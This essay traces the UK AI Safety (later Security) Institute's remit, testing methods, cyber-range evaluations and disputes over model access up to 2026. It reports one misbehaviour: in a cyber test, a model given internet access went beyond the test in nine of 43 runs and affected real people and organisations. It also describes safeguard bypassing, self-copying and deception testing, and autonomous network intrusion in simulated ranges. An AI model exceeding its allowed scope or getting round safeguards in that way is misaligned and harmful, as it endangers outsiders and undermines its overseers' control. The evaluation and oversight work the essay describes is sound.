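The institute needed to do research as well because evaluations might have "fundamental limitations". For example, testers can underestimate a model if they don't know how to get its best performance. DSIT wanted the institute to study problems like this, and to take up promising work that companies and universities were neglecting.

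The third function addressed the risk that a developer that discovered a danger in its own model might not tell its rivals, because it wanted to protect trade secrets or was worried about competition law. DSIT thought the institute could pass on such warnings as a trusted intermediary. DSIT also suggested a way for the public to report harm from AI systems already in use, and intended all of this to be voluntary.

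DSIT wrote that the institute was "not a regulator" and would not decide what the government's rules should be. Developers would remain responsible for releasing their models, and the institute had no legal power to make them hand one over. This probably made companies more willing to cooperate, since the institute could not punish them. But if the institute found something alarming, it could only warn the developer and the government.

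The case for a government tester was that few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced models, most tests took place inside the companies that made the models, and outsiders could not verify the results. In her letter to the Lords committee, Donelan added that tests involving national security could have legal consequences for a private tester.

The institute took on Hogarth, his team and his advisory board. It also got priority use of the government's new AI supercomputers and became the secretariat for Bengio's scientific report. DSIT promised to repeat the Taskforce's 2024 to 2025 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money, but did not give the annual figure. DSIT also planned to appoint a chief executive, although the institute's leaders since then have had the title of director.

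### The plan for testing

In his February 2024 report, Hogarth announced that Krueger was returning to academic work and that Chowdhury was also leaving, partly to focus on her other projects. Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield joined Yarin Gal as research directors. The institute then had 23 technical researchers and aimed for 50 to 60 by the end of the year.

Four days later the AI Safety Institute published its approach to evaluations. It planned to use four methods, which can be stages of a single investigation. Testers might begin with automated questions, which are quick to run on many models but give only a rough measure of each one's knowledge. If a model did well on, say, questions about viruses, specialists would then question it at length and try to break its safeguards. Human uplift studies would compare the model's help with that of existing tools such as web search. Finally,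 testers could turn the model into an agent by giving it a web browser and other tools, and see whether it could carry out a task by itself.

The uplift studies provide the best evidence about misuse, because they measure how much a model adds to what a person can do. But they are slow, and a study of one model may be out of date by the time the next one appears. Automated questions are quicker to run but provide weaker evidence, because they don't measure the model's effect on a person.

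The institute could not test every new model, so it chose those it thought most likely to be dangerous, judging partly by how much computing power was used in training and how many people would have access. It kept the details of its methods secret so that developers could not prepare their models for the tests.

The subjects of the tests had also changed since November. The institute had dropped disinformation from misuse, which now covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It had renamed "loss of control" as "autonomous systems" but planned to test much the same abilities. Its description of societal impacts no longer mentioned privacy, democracy or discrimination. Instead, the institute planned to study how talking to AI systems affects people and what they use the systems for.

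### Matching the Taskforce to the tests

The table compares the Taskforce's people and partners with the institute's plan of February 2024. A shared subject is only weak evidence that the Taskforce influenced the plan, because the institute could have chosen that subject for other reasons. Shared people or methods are better evidence.

| Field | In the Taskforce, 2023 | In the institute's plan, February 2024 | What carried over |
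|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Trail of Bits, led by Heidy Khlaaf | Misuse | Method at first: scoring models on each stage of an attack |
| Biology | Gryphon Scientific | Misuse, now with chemistry | Organisation: DSIT hired Gryphon again |
| Help for novices | Faculty | Human uplift studies | Method and organisation |
| Autonomy | ARC Evals (now METR), with Redwood Research and RAND | Autonomous systems | Method: giving an agent real tasks to complete alone |
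| Deception | Apollo Research | Part of autonomous systems | Subject, with Apollo's experiment as an example |
| Safeguards | Faculty and Advai | Safeguards | Method: Faculty's ways of bypassing them |
| Societal effects | Rumman Chowdhury and the Collective Intelligence Project | Societal impacts | Subject only: Chowdhury left and Summerfield took over |
| Alignment | David Krueger and Redwood Research | Basic research, with no testing area | Subject only: Krueger left and Irving arrived |
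| Governance | Jade Leung | No testing area | Person: Leung stayed and oversaw misuse tests |
| Unpredictable progress | A summit demonstration | No testing area | Nothing: it vanished as a separate subject |

Of the four researchers Hogarth had named as recruits in 2023, only Gal and Leung were still at the institute in February, but it had adopted much of its partners' methodology. The closest match is in autonomy testing. The institute planned to test whether models could "create copies of themselves online", and ARC Evals had been testing for the same ability before the Taskforce existed.

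Safeguards became a subject of study during the Taskforce's work. In 2023 the government asked Faculty to find out how much a model could help a novice do harm, but it announced no partner specifically to test safeguards. Faculty's researchers then found that they could easily bypass a model's safeguards. By February the institute had made safeguards one of its four areas and was advertising for someone to lead the work. The Taskforce's results therefore probably influenced this part of the remit, although DSIT had already included safeguards in its November paper.

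The change of leader seems to have mattered for the work on societal effects, which might have continued with bias under a different successor. Chowdhury had worked on the ethics of algorithms, while Summerfield is a cognitive neuroscientist. The institute published its test of biased careers advice that February, but wrote that it would now pay particular attention to "psychological and epistemic impacts", roughly, how AI affects people's minds and beliefs.

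Redwood's experiment, in which a weak model checked a stronger one's code, has a less obvious successor in Geoffrey Irving's work. Irving is best known for "debate", a proposal to have AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. It addresses the same problem Redwood was studying, which is how people can supervise systems that know more than they do. Hogarth wrote that in July 2023 a potential recruit told him he might get some good people, but perhaps never "someone like Geoffrey Irving". By February the team was good enough to attract Irving, so the first recruits may have influenced the institute's research partly through the people who joined after them.

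The AI Safety Institute also said that it had chosen its subjects by starting with serious, plausible risks for which it already had experts or could find a partner that did. This is the clearest evidence that Hogarth's choice of staff and partners in 2023 influenced the remit, because the available experts helped to determine the tests. It also gives some support to critics of his recruitment, since a subject that nobody on the team understood was less likely to be chosen.

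### Where else the remit could have come from

The security services could have done much of the work on misuse. They were already assessing cyberattacks and terrorism, GCHQ's director sat on the advisory board, and DSIT promised in its founding paper that the institute would draw on defence and national security experts. A government team with no alignment researchers would almost certainly have tested whether models could help hackers, and probably whether they could help with biological weapons.

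Companies had also suggested a role for the Taskforce. Clark (2023), a co-founder of Anthropic, published *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?* on 5 July, two months before Hogarth announced his first partners. He wanted the Taskforce to query companies' models over the internet and to run openly available ones, such as Meta's LLaMA, on its own computers. He also imagined the government letting a company release a new model only if British experts could first check it for a particular kind of misuse. The institute's remit was close to this, except that the government never made the tests a condition of release.

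In May 2023, before Hogarth's appointment, Toby Shevlane of DeepMind and colleagues published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. The paper listed dangerous abilities that developers should test for, including cyberattacks, deception, persuasion, acquiring weapons, self-copying and building new AI systems. All of these reappeared in DSIT's founding paper for the institute that November.

Shevlane's co-authors included Bengio and Christiano, who joined the Taskforce's advisory board; Leung, who joined its staff; Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project, who came to it on secondment; and Clark. The Taskforce therefore did not invent the institute's list of abilities, but several people who had helped write the earlier list were working with the government when DSIT wrote the new one. They may have brought the ideas with them, or officials may have read the paper.

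The Government Office for Science had also been consulting experts since April (GO-Science, 2023), and the institute named the government's discussion paper as the starting point for its risk areas.

Cyber and biology would therefore very probably have been in the remit even without the Taskforce's researchers. Self-copying and deception are less certain, because the intelligence analysts who wrote for the summit did not discuss loss of control. An institute staffed only by security officials might have left those tests to the companies for another year or two. The researchers probably contributed most by letting the government start testing for these risks early, with people who already knew how.

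### First results and the missing area

The AI Safety Institute published its first test results in May 2024, after testing publicly available models in April in four fields: cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems. It reported that the models could provide knowledge with both helpful and harmful uses in some fields but struggled in others. Basic jailbreaks still worked on them. These results are now mainly of historical interest.

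The institute also released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, for anyone to use. A university or another government can use it to run its own tests without rebuilding the same tools. Releasing Inspect may have spread the institute's methods further than its test results did, because the institute kept the details of many tests secret.

There were no results on societal impacts, one of the institute's four main areas. That omission supported an objection that unions and civil society groups had made to the summit. A test of a model's abilities can show whether it can attack a computer network, but not whether a hospital's staff will trust it too much. Many harms to society depend on where an organisation uses the model and who checks its answers, so someone who examines only the model, even after its release, can easily miss them.

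The institute largely accepted this point. In the same progress report, Hogarth wrote that "many of the risks from AI won't be inherent to the model" but would come from how people used it. He announced a programme to make society more resilient to such risks. DSIT had also planned from the beginning to study systems in use through usage data and incident reports.

The institute could also repeat the government's earlier argument that existing regulators and international bodies could deal with everyday harms. This is a good reason for a small team to start with dangerous abilities, but a weaker defence of a permanent institute whose remit includes societal impacts, because regulators may lack the skills to test these systems themselves. The plan for the public to report harms did not reappear in the February 2024 document.

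### The change of name

On 14 February 2025 the institute became the AI Security Institute. According to the online reference site Longterm Wiki, Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference and said the institute would focus on threats such as cyberattacks, fraud and biological weapons instead of bias and misinformation. The institute also set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI, including child exploitation and financial fraud.

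The change was smaller than the new name suggested. The institute had stopped listing disinformation as a form of misuse a year earlier, and its work on societal effects was already moving away from bias and towards psychology. It continued to work on loss of control, and its researchers still study deception and unsanctioned behaviour by AI agents.

After the renaming, a harm was more likely to be in the institute's remit if it involved an attacker or a criminal. The institute took on more work on fraud and child exploitation, and what it dropped was mainly work on unfairness, such as the careers advice that favoured teenagers with affluent parents. The change also doesn't fit the usual argument between people worried about present harms and people worried about future ones, because fraud and child exploitation are present harms.

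Persuasion stayed in the remit when the institute's name changed from "Safety" to "Security", perhaps because it fits under either name. A chatbot that is good at changing people's minds could manipulate a lonely user or spread propaganda for a hostile government. The AI Security Institute has since published a large experimental study of how conversational AI persuades people, in the journal *Science*.

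Unpredictable progress, a subject that had disappeared in 2024, also returned in another form. In December 2025 the institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which used two years of its tests to show how quickly models were improving, for example at apprentice-level cyber tasks. Unlike a single test, repeated tests let governments estimate what models may be able to do next. This is closer to the institute's original mission of minimising surprise.

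The institute has also measured how far openly available models lag behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks. Through most of 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months. More recently, the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models had 4 to 7 months earlier. People who download an open model can remove its safeguards, so governments can use the gap as a rough estimate of how long they have before a dangerous ability becomes available to almost anyone.

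### From hacking puzzles to simulated networks

The cyber tests best show how the work has developed since the Taskforce. In 2023, experts from Trail of Bits judged how well models did at separate parts of an attack. The institute then adapted "capture the flag" challenges, public puzzles in which a hacker breaks into a flawed system to find hidden text. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that these were not good enough for advanced models because they were too simple and unrealistic, and rarely included the monitoring that a real attacker has to avoid.

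The institute therefore began to build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with several kinds of computer and defences like those of a real organisation. A model has to find its own way from one machine to the next, and it can fail at any step. SpecterOps, a security company, designed and built some of these ranges, according to the institute's endorsement in SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*. The suppliers and the method had changed since the work with Trail of Bits, but the institute was still trying to answer the Taskforce's basic question of how much of an attack a model could carry out.

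By December 2026, AI models could carry out an entire cyberattack, at least in a simulation. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test of two OpenAI models on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range. It has stronger security than the range that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete, in April, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

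The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. Even so, a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run cost only $168. Delegates at Bletchley Park three years earlier had watched METR's agent fail to set up an email account.

The institute built its harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that protects British organisations from cyberattacks. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. In 2023 the government had to pay an outside company for its first cyber evaluation. It now has a team that can build a demanding test, run it on the latest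 models and pass the result to people who can act on it. But the institute will need still harder tests, because one that the best models pass every time can't show which of them is better.

### The move to the centre of government

In July 2026 the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) lists the institute among the responsibilities that moved to the Cabinet Office, whose core functions became part of the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. At the end of November, the institute's website still described it as part of DSIT, and a link in its report on Zero Energy led to an internal filing site still called "FoundationModelTaskforce", the name Hogarth had dropped in September 2023.

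AI strategy and the use of AI in public services also moved to the Cabinet Office. DSIT had separated the Taskforce's safety work from its public-service work in 2023, and the two are now in the same part of government again. As a result, the institute's warnings may reach the Prime Minister faster, but the institute now works beside officials whose job is to get more of the state to use AI and who may not welcome a finding that a model is unsafe.

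The limits DSIT set in 2023 have become more controversial as models have become more capable. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked that October whether the institute was still fit for purpose, and described it as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew louder. The researchers Hogarth recruited had helped the government learn what to test for, but whether it could run those tests before a model's release still depended on the companies.

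## Access to the models: what companies promised and what they gave

In 2023 private companies owned almost all the models that the Taskforce wanted to test, and no British law required them to share. By the end of the summit several had promised Britain access, but "access" can mean anything from an account that any customer could open to a complete copy of the model.

### What each kind of access lets a tester find out

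Most people use a model through a public interface, such as a chat page or an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send the model questions and get answers. The model stays on the company's computers. A tester with this access can find out what an ordinary user could do with the model and how easily someone could get round its safeguards. But if the model refuses to plan a cyberattack, the tester still doesn't know whether it could have planned one.

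To find that out, the tester needs a version with weaker safeguards or none. The company can turn off the filters that screen questions and answers, or supply a version it has not trained to refuse. In 2026 the institute tested Claude Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its general releases, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Such tests carry risks. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

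Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples of a particular task. A tester might train a model on a few hundred solved hacking problems and see how much it improves. This shows what a determined group could make the model do with modest effort, and whether its safeguards still work after the extra training. ARC Evals could not fine-tune GPT-4 for its self-copying tests, which is one reason it may have underestimated the model.

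The fullest access is to the weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves. Testers who have the weights can run the model on their own computers, which keeps their questions secret from the developer. They can also study what happens inside the model as it answers, for example to look for signs that it is concealing something. Such studies take a lot of computing power, and the Frontier AI Taskforce gave "large-scale interpretability experiments" of this kind as a reason for helping to set up Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol.

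Companies have most reason to refuse access to a model's weights, because anyone who steals the weights has stolen the model. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, told the *Guardian* that the companies' own security would not stop a hostile country from stealing them (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). If a government also held copies, thieves could target those too. There is no public sign that the institute has had the weights of a leading closed model, though it can download those of openly available models, as anyone can.

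The timing of access also matters. If testers find a problem before release, the company can fix it or delay the release, but they may be testing an unfinished version. In *Safety first?* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that studies the social effects of data and AI, warned of a "bait-and-switch". Small changes can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably, so a test of one version may reveal little about the one that millions of people use. After release, testers can examine the real product, but by then the company cannot take back an open model.

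### The promises of 2023

In June 2023 Sunak said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models. According to DailyAI's *UK Secures Access to Models from OpenAI, DeepMind, and Anthropic* (2023), the access was meant to help research on evaluation and safety. Early access would mean using a model before its public release, but the "or" allowed a company to give only "priority" access, by putting British researchers at the front of the queue for a model it had already released. If TIME's later account of the Downing Street meeting in May is right, the chief executives had already agreed privately to testing before release, which was a stronger promise than the one Sunak announced.

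On 30 October the Frontier AI Taskforce described the June promise in stronger terms, as "early and deeper access". Hogarth also wrote that the team had been working with the companies since June "to secure this world first model access". So after more than four months, the Taskforce did not yet have everything the companies had promised. The best-known demonstration at the summit, Apollo's trading experiment, used GPT-4, which had been on the market since March.

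Sunak claimed more at the end of the summit, saying that the companies there, including OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, had granted Britain "privileged access" (UK Tech News, 2023). The UK government's press release *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* described an agreed plan for testing models before and after release. UK Tech News wrote that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding, and TIME (2023) wrote that "details were light".

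The testing statement did not commit any company to hand over a model, and no public document seems to list which models the companies would share, how long before release, or with which safeguards turned off. Without such terms, a company and the government could sincerely disagree about what they had agreed.

### What the companies gave in 2024 and 2025

The AI Security Institute had one early success. In May 2024 it reported that it had tested a frontier model, which it did not name, before release, and that it had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies. The Chancellor had announced the test in that year's Budget.

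Politico had given a less flattering account the month before. Four people told its reporters that OpenAI and Meta, both about to release new models, had not given the institute access to test them before release. Anthropic had released new models in March and had not yet allowed pre-release testing either. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who had suggested a testing role for the Taskforce in 2023, now called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who then ran Meta's global affairs, objected to "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction". He said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

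In May the Ada Lovelace Institute wrote that three of the four major developers had failed to provide the pre-release access the UK's AI Safety Institute had asked for. Even testers who had access usually worked through an API and could not examine the training data, so they would have found it hard to detect dangerous abilities that nobody had thought to test for.

These accounts are compatible. The institute had tested one model, and companies can be "engaged" in talks for months without giving access to another. The companies gave less than Sunak had led the public to expect, but it is harder to say whether they broke a promise, because nobody outside the talks knows exactly what they had agreed to.

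Access improved later that year. Anthropic gave the institute its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model before releasing it in June. In November and December, the British and American institutes published joint pre-release tests of an upgraded Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. The two governments had agreed in April to cooperate on testing. Joint tests partly answered Clegg's complaint, because a company could satisfy both governments at once. But there is no complete public record of which companies cooperated. In *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, the institute's staff said they kept some results unpublished and wanted to work with more companies.

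By 2026 pre-release testing was fairly routine. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the institute had identified dozens of vulnerabilities through it. This gave companies a selfish reason to take part, because skilled outsiders were finding problems in their models for free. When Anthropic released a model that September without British testing, Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, called it the first time the company had bypassed the institute. That can only be true of the period after testing became routine, because Anthropic had also released its March 2024 models without British testing.

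### The White House steps in

The American government began controlling who could use the newest models before it turned its attention to the institute. In June 2026 it temporarily barred foreign users from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). The Commerce Department was worried that people could bypass the models' safeguards. In July two people told CNBC that the Trump administration was now deciding which companies and organisations could use new frontier models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Until then Anthropic and OpenAI had made those decisions themselves.

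The dispute over British testing followed in September:

- 1 September: Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations. The institute does not get it.
- 3 September: OpenAI releases its Astra model, which the institute tests that week.
- 9 September: Trade publications, citing the *Financial Times*, report that Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to the institute. The Cabinet Office replies that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic.
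- 22 September: Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.
- 24 September: Politico reports that the White House has asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until the American government has tested them.
- 25 September: A British official confirms the report to Bloomberg.
- 11 October: The *Telegraph* reports that the White House has reversed the request.
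- 12 October: The British government announces that the institute is testing the latest models.

Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) says Politico had two sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior American official. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. The official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. This makes some sense, because a model that can find unknown software flaws could help someone attack American networks before their owners fix them. But British networks run much of the same software, and the delay left Britain's testers less time to warn the owners of those networks.

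The official also gave a blunter reason, saying that the developers were "American companies" and that the White House had done the same "with every new frontier model". If so, the policy probably explains why Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1. Butcher writes that it does, and Stan reports that Anthropic appeared to have gone along with the request. But no one has published the date of the request, and Anthropic declined to comment to Politico. The institute still tested Astra in early September, perhaps because American officials had already finished reviewing it or because they applied the policy less strictly than the official claimed.

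*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the institute would not get access to the models of 22 September either. The institute still had some access, however. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) explains that the two are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 was on general sale, so British testers could presumably use it like any other customer. Without Mythos 5.1, though, they could not see how much the model would help a hacker once its ordinary safeguards were no longer in place, which is what the institute's cyber tests are meant to measure.

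Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, the time between Politico's report and the *Telegraph*'s. By then the institute had gone without Mythos 5.1 for nearly six weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI released at least five models in September alone, so the institute could miss several releases in a wait that long.

The reversal is less well documented than the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, relied on the *Telegraph*, and the White House and the two companies had not replied to Reuters when it was published. However, the Cabinet Office's announcement, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), supports the story, stating that the institute was testing the latest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". Officials did not publish any terms,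 so Britain may have no assurance that the White House won't make the same request again.

### What trusted researchers could and could not secure

Nearly all of Hogarth's recruits arrived after the companies made their original promise, but they may have helped turn it into actual tests. A company that lends out an unreleased model has to trust the testers not to leak it or misunderstand what they find. Jade Leung knew from her time at OpenAI roughly what a company could share and whom to ask. She and Irving could also ask for a version without safeguards and explain why the public version wouldn't do. Officials with no experience of such companies might have accepted an ordinary API account and thought the promise fulfilled.

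The dates give this argument only moderate support. Leung had been in government for six months, and Irving had already been appointed, when Politico reported that three companies had not let the institute test their models before release. Access improved in the second half of 2024, but by then the institute also had more staff and had published its first test results, and the United States had its own institute, where Paul Christiano was head of AI safety. Companies that wanted a good relationship with Washington had a new reason to take part in joint tests. GCHQ could also have offered a secure place to test models and staff used to keeping secrets, though probably not staff who knew how to get the best performance out of a language model.

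In September 2026 the institute lost access to the models despite having a large technical team, a record of useful findings and close contacts at both companies. According to the *Telegraph* report that Butcher relays, it regained access after Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, lobbied behind the scenes. The institute's reputation may have helped Narayan to argue that American companies benefited from British testing, but trust between researchers was not enough, and a minister had to make that argument to another government.

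The researchers also had no power to delay a launch. If they found a problem two days before a planned release, those who had worked at the company might have known whom to call, but the company could still release the model.

### The case for a legal power

The Ada Lovelace Institute argued in 2024 that Parliament should let the AI Safety Institute and other regulators demand access to models, training data and documentation, and block the release of unsafe models. It compared the existing arrangement to one in which drug companies set the standards for testing their own medicines and regulators could not refuse approval. AI companies would have to comply to do business in Britain, a market of nearly 70 million people.

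A legal duty to give access would remove the uncertainty about what companies had promised. It would also stop a company from choosing which of its models outsiders could examine, and so from withholding a model that might most need testing. Testers would no longer depend on the company's goodwill, so they could publish an embarrassing result without worrying about losing access to the next model.

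The best argument for keeping access voluntary is that companies that cooperate can provide more than a law could easily require. A company that wants the tests to work may lend engineers, turn off safeguards and explain odd results, while one that is only obeying the law may do no more than its lawyers advise. Parliament would also have to define which models to cover, which version the company must share and how early, and those definitions might soon be out of date. With a legal power to demand access, the institute might also lose some of the goodwill it gets from not being a regulator.

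A power to block releases would cause further difficulties. The Ada Lovelace Institute itself argued that tests of a model reveal little about the safety of the products people build with it. Regulators who relied on such tests could easily block a harmless model or approve a dangerous one. The institute also estimated that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, and suggested that fees on the industry might be needed to fund an AI regulator.

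A law would probably have helped more in early 2024 than in 2026. The companies that were slow to cooperate in 2024 had British customers, and Parliament could have made testing a condition of selling in Britain. But when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, only American organisations could use it, so a condition on British sales would not have applied. If the White House tells an American company not to share a model, a British law requiring the company to share it may only lead it to stay out of Britain. An agreement with Washington would deal with this more directly, though a future president could abandon it.

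### What the government has proposed

Labour seemed likely to legislate after it won the 2024 election. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The new UK government's stance on AI safety*, reported that the new government had indicated it would regulate AI more tightly than the Conservatives had. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether ministers would give the institute binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd answered that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). That approach suits products such as a hospital's diagnostic software, but it doesn't cover models that companies have not yet released, because they have no point of use.

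In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a much stricter law. Jones reports that Sobel's bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted, would ban the creation of superintelligent AI in Britain and make the government track and limit work that could lead to it. It is a private member's bill, and few of those become law without the government's support. The bill would also have limited effect on models that American companies develop in the United States.

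The government's own proposals, which Narayan announced on 12 October, are mainly about what happens when AI goes wrong. The Cabinet Office said it would consider how to identify and report serious incidents and near misses, and would look at strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect services such as hospitals and utilities. Its concerns included AI systems that evade human oversight. Incident reports would give the government information that pre-release tests can't, because some failures appear only when many people use a model. But the measures would not require a company to share a model before releasing it. Narayan told developers that they should "not release the system" if they could not control the risks, but current law allows them to ignore that advice.

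In his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the minister promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but not to rely on "law alone". To show that laws need expert institutions behind them, he recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories had achieved little until 1833, when it created four inspectors to enforce them. The comparison also counts against the present arrangement, because the factory inspectors had a legal right to enter a mill, whereas the institute has to ask for access.

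Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggested in November that the institute should depend less on privileged access. They want it to work on ways to verify companies' claims about their AI systems and to trace what AI agents do, and they think it could be an honest broker because it belongs to neither the United States nor China. The institute could do much of this without access to unreleased models, and it can already test public models and download open ones. But without early access, Britain would learn what a new closed model could do at about the same time as everyone else, including people who wanted to misuse it.
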